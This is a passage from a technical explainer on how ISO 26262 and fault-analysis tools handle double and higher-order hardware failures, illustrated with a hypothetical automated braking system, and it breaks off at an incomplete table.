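| 24 errors for each detector | 1,200 | 291,600 |
| 41 camera and 26 radar faults | 1,918 | 466,074 |
| The same faults at four severities each | 20,320 | 4,937,760 |

The four severities, which are part of the software, increase the count far more than the longer list does. At five minutes a cell, the last row would take over 400,000 hours.

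Using this list directly as the rows of a matrix causes two problems. Many of its entries, such as dead pixels or a cracked lens, are causes rather than failure modes, so they suit tests better than worksheets. The list also includes rain, fog and strong sunlight as faults, so an analyst who crosses it with weather conditions counts the weather twice and creates impossible cells, such as rain on the radar in dry weather.

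Lists of operating conditions are longer still. An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it should work, and ISO 34503 provides a standard vocabulary for describing it. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) puts that vocabulary into a form that software can check. Its description of a single lane includes four kinds of marking, seven kinds of lane and two directions of travel. These give 56 combinations, not counting lane width or speed limit, which would first have to be divided into bins.

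Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, extended part of ISO 34503 to 232 concepts: 27 traffic signs, 55 road markings, 96 elements of scenery, 12 kinds of weather and 42 "trigger conditions", such as signs that are hard to read. They chose concepts with a known impact on automated driving, so an analyst cannot dismiss most of the list as irrelevant. Pairing each kind of weather with each trigger condition gives 504 settings, twice the number in the braking example. Taking one concept from each of the five groups gives 71,850,240 possible settings. Multiplying those by 1,200 pairs gives about 86 billion cells.

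This is only a rough guide to the size of the problem, because many of those settings cannot occur, while a real street contains dozens of the concepts at once and also has moving traffic, which the list leaves out. A narrower environment can still produce many combinations. Proma (2025), in *SCALOFT*, modelled the conditions for a drone in an underground mine, including dust, light, airflow and methane, and found thousands of combinations before considering any pairs of failures. Simulating them all was often infeasible, so the first task was to choose which to test.

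## Which double failures does ISO 26262 make you examine?

For random hardware faults, such as a cracked solder joint or a corrupted memory cell, ISO 26262 lets analysts stop at pairs of faults in most cases and accept many of those pairs without calculation. The main rules are in Part 5 of the standard, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). In the braking system, they apply to the circuits that run the two detectors. The standard excludes "nominal performance" from its scope, so it is far from clear that its fault classes fit the mistakes a trained network makes on working circuits.

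The 2018 edition is still current, but ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on a draft successor to Part 5 on 14 October 2026, so clause numbers and thresholds may change.

### Classifying one fault

Analysts classify each fault separately for each safety goal. An actuator that jams with the brakes on violates the goal "the car does not brake without cause" on its own, but it does not violate "the car brakes for an obstacle in its path". For this reason, the SAFE Consortium's *Final specification for comparison of architecture* (2011), from a European project on modelling car safety, ties each fault's class to a specific goal. The examples here use the goal of braking for an obstacle.

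The braking system needs one more part to illustrate every class. Suppose the fusion unit has a watchdog, a small circuit that monitors a regular pulse from the unit's processor. If the pulse stops, the watchdog restarts the processor and lights a warning lamp.

ISO covers the classes in Part 10, clause 8.1, with a flow diagram in 8.1.8. In outline, the analyst works through five questions:

1. Can the fault help to violate the safety goal, alone or with other faults? If not, it is a safe fault.
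2. Would it violate the goal by itself if there were no safety mechanisms? If not, it is a multiple-point fault, and the analyst skips to question 4.
3. Does a safety mechanism cover the element? If none does, the fault is a single-point fault. If one does but cannot control this fault, it is a residual fault. If the mechanism does control it, harm requires a further fault, so it is a multiple-point fault.
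4. Does a safety mechanism detect and report the multiple-point fault within the set interval? If so, it is a detected fault.
5. Does the driver notice it within that interval? If so, it is a perceived fault. If not, it is latent.

| Hardware fault in the braking system | What happens | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The fusion unit's workshop data port breaks | Braking works as before | Safe |
| The brake actuator's motor burns out | No braking; the actuator has no safety mechanism | Single-point |
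| The fusion processor miscalculates but keeps sending pulses | No braking order; the watchdog does not react | Residual |
| A flipped memory bit freezes the fusion processor | The watchdog restarts it and lights the lamp | Detected multiple-point |
| The camera loses power, and its picture on the dashboard goes black | The radar still triggers braking; the driver notices | Perceived multiple-point |
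| The watchdog's timer stops | Nothing, until the processor freezes | Latent multiple-point |

The camera fault could also count as detected if the monitor reports it in time. In *Toward an Efficient Generation of ISO 26262 Automotive Safety Analyses*, Cherfi (2015) first asks whether the driver perceives a fault, then whether a safety mechanism detects it, so this fault would count as "perceived". The order makes little practical difference, because neither classification makes the fault latent.

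Cherfi's sequence also separates controlling a fault from reporting it. If a mechanism controls a fault but alerts nobody, the fault is latent. For example, if a watchdog restarted the processor without lighting the lamp, the brakes would keep working but the fault would be latent. This seems right, because even if the processor froze every day, the driver would have no reason to visit a workshop, and a single watchdog failure would then be enough to cause an accident.

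Under clause 6.4.7 of Part 5, a mechanism also gets no credit in the hardware metrics if it cannot act within the fault tolerant time interval, which is roughly how long a fault can be present before a hazard arises. In the braking matrix scene, the car has 4.75 metres to spare at 10 metres per second, so a restart must take less than about half a second. If it takes a full second, the analyst has to treat a freeze as if there were no watchdog.

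One component's failures usually belong to several classes. In an illustrative example from Cherfi, the unit that calculates the torque for an electric car's motor fails at 1,000 FIT, and a watchdog covers 90 per cent of those failures. The other 100 FIT are residual. The driver learns of 90 per cent of the covered failures, so 810 FIT are detected or perceived and 90 FIT are latent.

### A fault and its own safety mechanism

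The standard's definition of a dual-point failure centres on pairs like the frozen processor and the stopped watchdog. According to a note in Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, part of the manual for a safety-analysis program, the dual-point failures that the standard addresses "include at least those where one fault affects a safety related element" and the other affects the mechanism that should have kept the car safe.

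These pairs matter because a safety mechanism does nothing visible until something else fails. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* gives broken detection circuitry as a typical latent fault. The broken circuitry is harmless by itself, but it can let an unsafe condition go undetected. The US military standard of 1980 singled out safety devices and undetectable failures for much the same reason.

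There are also far fewer of these pairs than in a full matrix. If each of 100 faults has its own safety mechanism, and each mechanism can fail in one way, there are 100 pairs to examine. A full matrix of the same 200 failure modes has 19,900 pairs.

The words "at least" matter because an analyst who examined only these pairs would miss the combination of late fusion and weak brakes. These two failures together cause a collision, but neither part is a safety mechanism for the other.

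This pair also shows that the classification is circular. The car still stops in time when only the fusion output is late, so an analyst who has not tried the delay together with weak brakes will answer "no" to question 1 and classify the delay as safe. Ansys also notes that an analyst can recognise a dual-point fault only after identifying the dual-point failure, for example from the cut sets of a fault tree. The analyst therefore has to find the dangerous pairs before using the five questions, and any overlooked pair will leave two faults in the wrong class.

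### Why the analysis usually stops at two

The order of a failure is the number of independent faults needed to cause it. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2021) summarises the rule that failures of an order above two count as safe unless the safety concept requires otherwise. For the hardware metrics, clause 8.2 of Part 5 lets analysts leave out faults of higher order unless the technical safety concept, which assigns safety requirements to the parts of the design, shows them to be relevant.

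In the braking system, the silently stopped monitor counts as a safe fault under this default, because an accident also requires both detectors to fail. Cherfi treats all "second-order" safety mechanisms this way, which are those that check another mechanism or reveal a hidden fault. The 1980 military standard had no such cut-off, so the monitor would have stayed in the analysis.

Third-order failures are not unusual. *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis without Modularization and Transformation* (2015) has an ASIL D example in which transistors control an actuator. If its description of the circuit is correct, a transistor that wrongly switches on activates the actuator only when a second transistor does the same and another fault occurs elsewhere. The paper's failure table still marks the first transistor's fault as dangerous.

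If applied mechanically, the default would reduce scrutiny of designs with more backups. Suppose the braking system gains a lidar detector that can also trigger braking. All three detectors must now fail before the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, so every detector fault moves from order two to order three. These faults would all be classified as safe, and nobody would have to check whether a failed detector could go unnoticed for years.

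Clauses 9.4.2.4 and 9.4.3.2 bring combinations of three or more faults back into the analysis for designs that rely on redundancy. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues, 2019) quotes the condition from 9.4.3.2, under which analysts must go beyond pairs "when the technical safety concept is based on redundant safety mechanisms". The lidar design seems to qualify, because a spare detector controls the effects of the other detectors' faults.

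It is less clear how far the exception reaches. Ghadhab's and Schmid's teams both included BMW engineers and studied automated driving systems with backup channels, but they differ on how many failures to combine. Ghadhab and colleagues call failures of higher order "highly relevant" and include them in fault trees of up to 300 elements, though they assume that no other fault occurs while a transient fault, which vanishes quickly, is present. Schmid and colleagues stop at pairs, partly to keep the number of system states manageable. With only two channels, one failure in each is often enough to disable both, so stopping at pairs probably misses less than it would with three channels.

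Practice also varies among suppliers. Cherfi ignores cut sets above a chosen order and says the limit is usually three. The standard's default is two, so a limit of three would keep the combined failure of camera, radar and lidar in the analysis.

An analysis can examine a double failure and still accept its effect. Schmid and colleagues list 48 failures of the BMW system as both the rows and columns of a matrix, and each cell records what the system should do. If steering fails in the main channel, the backup channel takes over. If the backup's power supply then fails too, the specified result is "inactive", because nothing is left to take over. The team checked each pair in both orders, 2,256 cases in all, because the order of the failures can change the correct response. The whole verification found one flaw, in which unusual timing while a communication line recovered could activate two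 operating modes at once.

### The plausibility test

Clause 9 of Part 5 offers two ways to show that the remaining risk is low enough. The first adds up the risk into a single failure rate for each safety goal, called PMHF. The second is the evaluation of each cause of safety goal violation (EEC) in clause 9.4.3, which ISO describes as a cut-set analysis. A manufacturer can choose either, but only EEC includes the plausibility test.

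The test uses latent-fault coverage, which is the share of a part's failure rate that a safety mechanism or the driver prevents from staying hidden. For ASIL D, a dual-point failure is plausible if at least one of these conditions holds:

- either of the two parts has latent-fault coverage below 90 per cent;
- one of the two faults stays latent for longer than the detection interval.

For ASIL C, the coverage threshold is 80 per cent. If neither condition holds, the failure is implausible and the analyst accepts it without further evaluation. A plausible failure may still be acceptable if the parts' failure rates and coverage meet set limits.

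The safety concept specifies the detection interval. If it doesn't, a note to clause 6.4.8 lets engineers working on ASIL C and D goals set the interval to at most one power-up to power-down cycle, which is one drive for most cars.

Assume that the braking goal is ASIL D and the interval is one drive. Here is how the test treats two pairs.

| | Frozen fusion processor and stopped watchdog | Dead camera chip and dead radar chip |
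|---|---|---|
| What reveals the faults | The watchdog's lamp reveals the freeze; a self-test at every start checks the watchdog | The monitor warns when the detectors persistently disagree |
| Latent-fault coverage | 99% for the processor, 95% for the watchdog | 95% for each chip |
| Revealed within one drive? | Yes | Not always |
| Result | Implausible: accepted | Plausible: needs further evaluation |

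The detector pair has high coverage and falls short only because a fault can go undetected for too long. When the chip running the camera detector fails, the detector's output reads "clear road". On an empty road at night, the radar output is also "clear road", so the two agree and the monitor detects no fault. The driver can get home, switch off the car and set out the next morning with the camera detector still not working. A self-test of both chips at every start would solve this much more reliably than a better monitor.

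Without its self-test, the watchdog's latent-fault coverage would be zero and the pair would be plausible. If the test covered 85 per cent of the watchdog's faults instead of 95, the pair would be plausible for an ASIL D goal but not for an ASIL C one.

The time condition is somewhat awkward. A self-test that covers 95 per cent of the watchdog's faults misses the other 5 per cent, which stay latent well beyond one drive. Taken literally, the condition would therefore make almost every pair plausible, and the coverage threshold would be pointless. Presumably the condition applies to the faults that the test can find and only limits how long the test may take to find them.

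A more serious weakness is that the test ignores how often the parts fail. If both parts failed a hundred times as often, with the same coverage and self-test, the double failure would be roughly ten thousand times as frequent but would still count as implausible. Schmid and colleagues describe plausibility as a question of "probability of occurrence and dependencies", which is a better criterion than the test. Coverage and detection time are only rough substitutes for probability, and neither shows whether one event could break both parts.

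### Showing that the faults are independent

All of these rules assume that the faults are independent, so that analysts can multiply their probabilities. Dependent failures violate that assumption. As Ansys defines them, they include common cause failures, where one event makes several elements fail, and cascading failures, where one element's failure causes another to fail.

ISO 26262 requires a separate analysis of dependent failures in clause 7 of Part 9, and Annex C gives a framework for finding them. For each pair of parts whose independence matters, the analysts look for anything that could make both fail. Common candidates are a shared power supply or data line, heat or vibration that reaches both parts, and a manufacturing defect in two identical chips. The engineers must then remove the shared cause, control its effects or explain why it is not a credible risk.

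In the braking system, the processor and its watchdog need this check even though they passed the plausibility test. If the watchdog takes its timing from the processor's clock, a broken clock stops both the pulses and the timer that should detect their absence. The processor freezes, nothing restarts it and no warning lamp comes on. A single fault then disables braking, where the analysis had assumed two, despite the parts' 95 and 99 per cent coverage. Giving the watchdog its own clock removes the problem.

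The two detectors could have a similar weakness in their power supply. If one fuse feeds both, a blown fuse disables the camera and the radar together. Schmid and colleagues handle this by giving the power supply its own place in the matrix, so that its failure shuts down every control unit connected to it. The analyst can then see the common cause as a single failure instead of guessing at it from pairs of failures.

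Manufacturers also have a strong incentive to conclude that redundant elements are sufficiently independent, because ASIL decomposition then allows them to divide a strict safety requirement between the elements and develop each to a lower ASIL. If they miss a common cause, it can make the backup fail along with the primary element, and both will have been developed to a lower standard than the safety goal needed.

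The analyst should search for common causes before discarding any combination of failures as high-order or implausible. In the design with three detectors, an analyst who applies the order limit first might drop the triple failure of camera, radar and lidar without noticing that all three run on the same fuse. A blown fuse would then be a single-point fault, which has to be examined whatever the order limit is.

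## How does ISO 26262 put a number on hidden faults?

The plausibility test does not depend on how often parts fail. Part 5 of ISO 26262 has three measures that do. The single-point fault metric is a percentage that rises as fewer faults can violate a safety goal directly. The latent-fault metric, also a percentage, rises as fewer faults can stay hidden. The probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF) estimates how often hardware faults will violate the goal. All three apply only to hardware, and a learned detector's mistakes have no comparable rate per hour.

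### The two percentages

The analyst divides each part's failure rate among the fault classes, then adds up each class across all the safety-related hardware:

**single-point fault metric = 1 − (single-point + residual) / total**

**latent-fault metric = 1 − latent / (total − single-point − residual)**

The second formula removes single-point and residual faults because they violate the goal on their own, so they never stay hidden until a second fault occurs.

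Suppose the braking system's safety-related hardware fails at 1,000 FIT, of which 8 FIT is single-point or residual and 80 FIT is latent. The single-point fault metric is 1 − 8/1,000, or 99.2 per cent. That leaves 992 FIT, so the latent-fault metric is 1 − 80/992, or 91.9 per cent. Both meet the reference targets for ASIL D:

| | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
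| Latent-fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| PMHF | below 100 FIT | below 100 FIT | below 10 FIT |

ISO 26262 requires the latent-fault metric only for ASIL D and recommends it for ASIL B and C. Manufacturers can also take their targets from a similar design with a good record.

Annex E of the standard works through the example of a small control unit with an ASIL C goal that a valve must not stay closed for too long at high speed. The unit's safety-related parts have a total failure rate of 157 FIT, of which 5.48 FIT is residual and 12.8 FIT is latent. The latent-fault metric is 91.6 per cent, well above its target, even though nothing tests the watchdog, which accounts for 10 of the 12.8 FIT. The single-point fault metric is 96.5 per cent, slightly below its target.

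### How a percentage can improve while the hardware gets worse

The designers of that control unit could reach the 97 per cent needed to pass without fixing any faults. If they added unnecessary parts with a combined failure rate of 26 FIT to a safety mechanism, the total rate would rise to 183 FIT and the residual rate would stay at 5.48 FIT. ISO tells reviewers to look for this kind of padding.

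The same thing can happen without any intent to pad. Grosse, Hampton and colleagues, in *ISO 26262 Fault Analysis in Safety Mechanisms*, analysed a memory queue with an error-correcting code, which stores extra bits so that the circuit can find and repair errors. The code protects the stored data but not the control circuitry around it. They then enlarged the queue from 16 entries to 1,024:

| | 16 entries | 1,024 entries |
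|---|---|---|
| Possible faults in the protected memory | 9,752 | 613,054 |
| Possible faults in the unprotected control circuitry | 658 | 17,466 |
| Single-point fault metric | 90.60% | 97.17% |
| Latent-fault metric | 76.62% | 87.45% |

The larger queue has about 27 times as many unprotected control faults, yet both percentages are better because the protected memory grew by an even larger factor. In a car, parts with high failure rates can have a similar effect. ISO warns that a design could meet the targets through its wires, fuses and connectors while the analyst disregards parts that fail less often. Its remedy is to set separate targets for each kind of hardware.

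The percentages also depend on how detailed the analysis is. For the smaller queue, Grosse and colleagues first estimated a single-point fault metric of 85.35 per cent using cautious assumptions. A detailed fault analysis raised it to 90.60 per cent, moving the same circuit from below the ASIL B target to above it. Ghadhab and colleagues quote the standard's requirement that metrics be "precise enough to differentiate between different architectures", which is hard to reconcile with a five-point change on identical hardware.

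### The failure rate of one element and its monitor

PMHF is an absolute rate, so padding the design with parts that don't affect safety cannot lower it. Das and Taylor (2016), in *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, show how to calculate it for an electric power steering system. A driver chip controls the current to the steering motor. If the chip fails and sends too much current, the car steers without a command. A monitor compares the measured current with the commanded current and opens a relay to cut the power if they disagree. Each time the car starts, a self-test checks that the relay still switches.

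The calculation needs six quantities:

- *E*, the failure rate of the element (the driver chip)
- *M*, the failure rate of the monitor (here, only its relay)
- *X*, the share of the element's faults that a working monitor catches
- *Y*, the share of the monitor's faults that the self-test finds
- *T*, the operating life of the vehicle
- *t*, the time between self-tests

An accident can happen in three ways. In the first, the element fails in a way the monitor cannot catch, at a rate of E(1 − X). This residual part exists even if the monitor never breaks.

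Alternatively, when the element fails, the monitor may already have a fault that the self-test cannot find. Nobody repairs such a fault, so the chance that the monitor has one by the end of the vehicle's life is about M(1 − Y)T.

Finally, the monitor may pass its self-test and then break before the next one. Such a fault lasts half the test interval on average, so the chance that the monitor is in this state at any moment is about M × Y × t/2.

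The last two cases matter only for the element's faults that a working monitor would have caught, which occur at a rate of E × X. Adding everything up gives:

**PMHF ≈ E(1 − X) + E × X × [M(1 − Y)T + M × Y × t/2]**

Das and Taylor reach this result by calculating the probability of an accident over the whole life and dividing it by *T*. The exact probability that a part with failure rate λ fails within *T* hours is 1 − e^(−λT), which is almost equal to λT for rates this low.

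In their example, the driver chip fails at 28 FIT, the monitor detects 90 per cent of its faults, the car operates for 9,500 hours and the self-test runs once an hour. For illustration, assume that the relay fails at 10 FIT and that the self-test detects 90 per cent of the relay's faults.

| How the accident happens | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chip fault that the monitor cannot catch | 28 × 0.1 | 2.8 FIT |
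| Relay already has a fault that the self-test cannot find | 28 × 0.9 × (10⁻⁸ × 0.1 × 9,500) | 0.00024 FIT |
| Relay breaks between self-tests | 28 × 0.9 × (10⁻⁸ × 0.9 × 0.5) | 0.0000001 FIT |

The relay faults that the self-test misses contribute about 2,000 times as much as those it finds. A self-test that detects more faults would therefore help, but running the same one more often would make almost no difference.

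### Why the double failures look negligible

The double failures add less than 0.01 per cent to the total here. When Das and Taylor analysed the driver chip more fully with representative values, 99.98 per cent of the accident probability came from the single-point side of the fault tree. They say it is reasonable to estimate PMHF from that side alone early in a project, but warn that this estimate "is not conservative" because leaving out the double failures always makes it too low.

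How much the shortcut underestimates the risk depends on the design. In the braking system, a failed camera chip has no residual part, because the radar still triggers braking. The danger arises only if the radar chip fails too, so the shortcut would put the risk from the two chips at zero.

PMHF is also a poor guide to whether the steering system needs its self-test. Without the test, every relay fault would stay hidden and the double-failure part would rise tenfold, to 0.0024 FIT, but the total would still be 2.8 FIT. The latent-fault metric changes much more. If the driver notices whenever the monitor cuts the power, removing the test lowers the metric for the chip and relay alone from 97.2 to 71.6 per cent, below the targets for ASIL C and D.

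The required test barely changes the estimated risk, but that estimate depends on uncertain failure rates. If both parts failed 100 times as often as expected, the residual term would rise 100-fold to 280 FIT, while the double-failure term without the test would rise 10,000-fold to about 24 FIT. The two percentages would stay the same because they are ratios. ISO lists robustness to uncertain failure rates among their purposes.

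### Which fault comes first

The steering calculation overstates the rate of dangerous double failures. It multiplies the chance that the relay fails during the car's life by the chance that the chip does, which includes cases where the chip fails first. In those cases the relay still works and cuts the power, so no accident follows. For constant, low failure rates, the two orders are about equally likely, so the correct figure is about 0.00012 FIT instead of 0.00024.

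Sakurai (2026), in a Japanese blog post on the PMHF formula, derives the factor of one half by integrating over the vehicle's life. The result matches the formula in the first edition of ISO 26262. Das and Taylor describe the dangerous order correctly in words, but their formula halves only the test-interval part.

Halving is right only if the monitor reacts by making the system safe. Annex H of the standard gives an example where it does not. An electronic filter removes noise from a component's signal but raises no alarm. Whether the component becomes noisy first or the filter fails first, the first fault goes unnoticed and the second causes a violation, so the full product applies.

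The annex also includes a processor whose watchdog detects faults and switches the system to a safe state. The pairs of parts have the same failure rates as each other, but very different metrics. The percentages below are for each pair alone, and the PMHF figures assume a life of 10,000 hours.

| | Processor and watchdog | Component and filter |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates | 100 and 40 FIT | 100 and 40 FIT |
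| Share of the first part's faults controlled | 60% | 99.9% |
| Residual faults | 40 FIT | 0.1 FIT |
| Latent faults | 4 FIT | 139.9 FIT |
| Single-point fault metric | 71.4% | 99.9% |
| Latent-fault metric | 96% | 0% |
| PMHF | about 40 FIT | about 0.14 FIT |

The filter pair has the worst possible latent-fault metric but would violate its goal nearly 300 times less often. The latent-fault metric alone is therefore a bad way to rank designs, though an alarm on the filter would still be worthwhile.

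ISO makes an exception for transient faults that a safety mechanism completely repairs, such as a flipped memory bit that an error-correcting code corrects and writes back. Analysts can count these faults as detected even if the driver is never notified. The exception seems to apply when a flipped bit freezes the braking system's fusion processor and the watchdog restarts it without lighting the lamp. The same fault would be latent under Cherfi's sequence of questions.

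### How long a fault stays in the car

The exposure duration is how long a fault can be present before somebody repairs it or the system makes it harmless. It can be a few milliseconds if continuous monitoring triggers a safe state, or the whole life of the vehicle if nothing monitors the part. For faults that produce a warning, it includes the time to detect the fault and the time until the vehicle reaches a workshop. ISO gives example assumptions for the time until the workshop visit, counted in trips of one hour for cars and ten hours for trucks and buses.

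Suppose the camera chip and the radar chip each fail at 100 FIT and either can fail first. The rate at which both have failed is about 2 × (10⁻⁷)² × the exposure duration in hours. The table ignores the time needed to detect the first fault.

| What the driver notices after the first failure | Assumed trips before repair | Rate of double failure in a car |
|---|---|---|
| Red warning light | 1 | 0.00002 FIT |
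| Amber warning light, or a change in how the car drives | 20 | 0.0004 FIT |
| Fewer driving support features | 50 | 0.001 FIT |
| Fewer comfort features | 200 | 0.004 FIT |
| Nothing | Never repaired (9,500-hour life) | 0.095 FIT |

An amber warning light reduces the rate of double failure by a factor of about 240 compared with no warning. In a truck, 20 trips take 200 hours, so the double-failure rate with the same light is ten times higher than in a car.

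These are assumptions about how people behave, and the average depends heavily on the few who do nothing. A fault that occurs at a random point in the car's life and is never repaired lasts 4,750 hours on average. If one owner in 20 never responds to the amber light and the others have the fault repaired after 20 hours, the average exposure is more than 250 hours and the rate is about 13 times the one in the table.

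### What a target of 10 FIT means

A million cars that each drive 400 hours a year at exactly 10 FIT would together violate the safety goal about four times a year. However, ISO says that the target values "do not have an absolute significance" and are useful for comparing a new design with existing ones. The targets are also meant for use with handbook failure rates, which tend to be too high, so a manufacturer using lower rates from real cars may need a stricter target.

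The limit can also apply to each system separately. If up to ten systems could violate the same ASIL D goal, each may have the full 10 FIT, for a total of 100 FIT. Engineers then divide each system's 10 FIT among its parts. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the example of a ready-made control unit rated at 3 FIT, which would leave 7 FIT for the rest of the system.

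Shared hardware makes this division harder. In an example from ISO, one system sends 1,000 signals to another, and an error in any of them could violate the goal. All the signals pass through the same control unit, and one fault there can corrupt all of them. Adding up the signals' failure rates would count that fault up to 1,000 times, so it may not be reasonable to give each signal a thousandth of the budget.

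### The totals do not name the dangerous pairs

For the valve control unit, ISO estimates the rate of double failures with a single multiplication. The detected faults add up to about 70 FIT and the latent faults to 12.8 FIT, and multiplying these totals by each other and by a life of 10,000 hours gives 0.009 FIT. This pairs every detected fault with every latent one, even if the two are unrelated, and leaves out pairs in which both faults are latent. The component and its filter have no detected faults, so the same multiplication gives zero for them, although the correct figure is about 0.04 FIT.

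Das and Taylor describe a more cautious version, which multiplies the summed probability of latent faults by the failure rate of all the safety-related hardware. For the valve unit this gives about 0.02 FIT. It is useful as an upper estimate, but it is no more help in deciding which pairs to fix.

A power steering control unit from Thyssenkrupp Components has one such pair. *Simulation-based Safety Assessment of High-level Reliability Models* (2020) describes a slightly altered version in which three sensors measure the same thing and the controller takes a vote. A sensor that shuts down is easy to detect, but one that drifts still seems to work. The two good sensors outvote a single drifting one, but if two drift, they outvote the good one and the controller acts on a wrong value. The model assumes that any two drifting sensors agree. This is cautious, because sensors that drift independently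 might well give three different readings. Adding up the sensors' failure rates would not show that two drifting sensors are dangerous while one is not.

Das and Taylor say that finding the specific combinations requires a full fault tree. That may be too much work for an automated car. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* says the necessary computing hardware is several orders of magnitude beyond that of traditional car controls, and expects many of the standard's detailed analyses to become very burdensome or even impossible.

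Overlooking a dangerous pair, such as late fusion with weak brakes, can improve the score, because analysts may then class the faults as safe, and safe faults count in a design's favour in both percentages. If they wrongly class 30 of the braking system's 80 FIT of latent faults as safe, the system's latent-fault metric rises from 91.9 to 95 per cent.

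## How can software find dangerous combinations without trying them all?

Software can simulate combinations of failures to find their effects, starting with the most likely combinations, or it can start from an accident and work backwards to the failures that could cause it. Both methods suit wiring, pumps and valves. Learned components are harder to analyse because their errors are frequent and don't follow a short rule.

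### Simulating the likeliest combinations

Price's program for car wiring, AutoSteve, reads a circuit diagram and works out where current flows. It treats every resistance as zero, finite or infinite, so it needs no exact values. The engineer lists the circuit's functions, such as "main headlights on", and the parts that must be active for each one. The program simulates the fault-free circuit through its switch settings, then repeats the simulation with a failure in place. Any function that goes missing or appears unexpectedly is an effect of that failure.

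Price's *AutoSteve* describes a fault whose effect surprised an engineer. When the left headlamp cluster lost its ground connection, eight lamps lit up instead of two. The engineer first blamed the model, but current really was flowing back through unpowered fuses and switches.

The same simulation can handle several failures at once, but a lighting circuit with 214 single failures has about 2.6 × 10⁶⁴ possible combinations. Price (1997) therefore estimated each combination's probability by multiplying the approximate probabilities of its failures, and simulated only combinations more likely than one in a billion. The program also skipped contradictory combinations, such as a wire that is both broken and shorted to ground. A further filter shortened the report.

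| Stage | Combinations left |
|---|---|
| All possible combinations | about 2.6 × 10⁶⁴ |
| Likelier than one in a billion | 6,735 |
| Kept in the report | 342 (214 single failures and 128 multiple) |

The simulation took about an hour and a half. The final filter drops a combination if its effects match those of one of its members, or are just the members' effects added together. If one failure disables the main headlights and another disables the dipped ones, an engineer learns nothing new from a report that the pair disables both. This filter removed about 98 per cent of the simulated multiple failures. Price and Taylor later applied the strategy to a range of electrical subsystems and concluded that it works well for realistically complex ones. Ford adopted AutoSteve internationally.

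The probability threshold was stricter than necessary for pairs. The program simulated at most 29 per cent of the circuit's 22,791 pairs. At the same speed, on a 1990s computer, it could have simulated every pair in about five hours and every triple in about 15 days. An analyst with one circuit of this size could simulate all the pairs and apply the threshold only to larger groups.

The final filter is more worrying, because it can remove latent faults. In the braking matrix, a stopped monitor hides a failed camera detector. The pair has no visible effect, the same as the stopped monitor alone, so the filter would discard it. An extra rule would prevent this by keeping any pair in which one failure suppresses a warning that the other would have triggered.

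Frequent errors also make the threshold much less useful. Suppose each of the braking system's 48 detector errors occurs independently in one encounter in 100. Four of them together have a probability of one in 100 million, which still meets the threshold. Up to 213,052 combinations would then need simulating, over 30 times as many as in the lighting circuit, even though the braking system has fewer than a quarter as many single failures.

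Price also warns that some of the worst design problems come from interactions between subsystems, which an analysis of one circuit at a time leaves out. The braking system has sensors, computers and brakes, so most of its dangerous pairs could come from such interactions.

### Working backwards from the accident

Walker and colleagues use a tool called HiP-HOPS (Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies). For each component, engineers list which input problems and internal failures cause each output problem. A pump, for example, delivers no flow if it loses power, receives no inflow, breaks mechanically or becomes blocked. This description is the same wherever the pump is used, so engineers can store it in a library and reuse it.

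Here are four such rules for the braking system, assuming that one fuse feeds both detectors:

- no camera report = camera misses OR fuse blows
- no radar report = radar misses OR fuse blows
- no braking order = fusion unit fails OR (no camera report AND no radar report)
- no braking = actuator fails OR no braking order

The software starts from "no braking" and keeps replacing each output problem with its causes. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) describes MOCUS, a well-known procedure for this. An AND gate adds entries to an existing set, and an OR gate creates more sets.

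| Step | Sets after the step |
|---|---|
| Start | {no braking} |
| Replace "no braking" | {actuator}, {no braking order} |
| Replace "no braking order" | {actuator}, {fusion unit}, {no camera report, no radar report} |
| Replace "no camera report" | {actuator}, {fusion unit}, {camera misses, no radar report}, {fuse, no radar report} |
| Replace "no radar report" | {actuator}, {fusion unit}, {camera misses, radar misses}, {camera misses, fuse}, {fuse, radar misses}, {fuse} |
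| Remove sets with unneeded failures | {actuator}, {fusion unit}, {fuse}, {camera misses, radar misses} |

The result lists the shared fuse as a single failure. The software did no work to rule out irrelevant pairs, such as a stopped monitor with a broken workshop data port, because neither failure appears in any rule that leads to "no braking".

Backward search avoids most of the enumeration. Walker and colleagues say it typically takes seconds for a system with hundreds of components. In *Engineering Failure Analysis & Design Optimisation with HiP-HOPS*, Papadopoulos, Walker and colleagues report a few seconds even for complex models with thousands of failure modes. They consider forward simulation usually impractical for more than two failures at once. The reported search times exclude writing the component rules, which people still do mostly by hand.

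### From cut sets to a worksheet

The abstract system in which C and D look harmless alone has four component failures and two system failures. Its minimal cut sets are:

- system failure 1: {A} or {B, C}
- system failure 2: {A}, {B} or {C, D}

To build an FMEA from the cut sets, for each component failure the program finds every set that contains it. It lists the other members of each set in the second column.

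| Component failure | Together with | System failure |
|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | 1 and 2 |
| B | nothing | 2 |
| B | C | 1 |
| C | B | 1 |
| C | D | 2 |
| D | C | 2 |

The table's row for B with C lists only system failure 1, but system failure 2 also occurs because B causes it on its own. Anyone using the table to fill in a double-failure matrix has to add the effects of each single failure.

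### When the order of failures matters

Cut sets do not record order. Walker's team added it with an extension called Pandora, which gives the rules three more operators besides AND and OR:

- X occurs before Y, and both occur;
- X and Y occur at the same moment;
- X occurs first, whether or not Y follows.

In the team's standby example, the system loses its output if the primary and standby units both fail, in either order. It also does so if the switch that starts the standby fails before the primary or at the same moment. If the switch fails after the primary, the standby is already running and the output continues. An ordinary AND gate would treat failure of both the switch and the primary as dangerous in any order, which roughly doubles the pair's estimated frequency, as in the power steering calculation.

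Pandora also deletes any result that would require an impossible sequence, such as X before Y, Y before Z and Z before X.

In a second example, an electronic braking system has an actuator and a rotation sensor at each wheel, a shared data bus and two control units. Certain failures make a brake lock its wheel. The team compared what happens when the two left wheels lock in different orders:

| Left wheels that lock | Effect on the car | Severity |
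|---|---|---|
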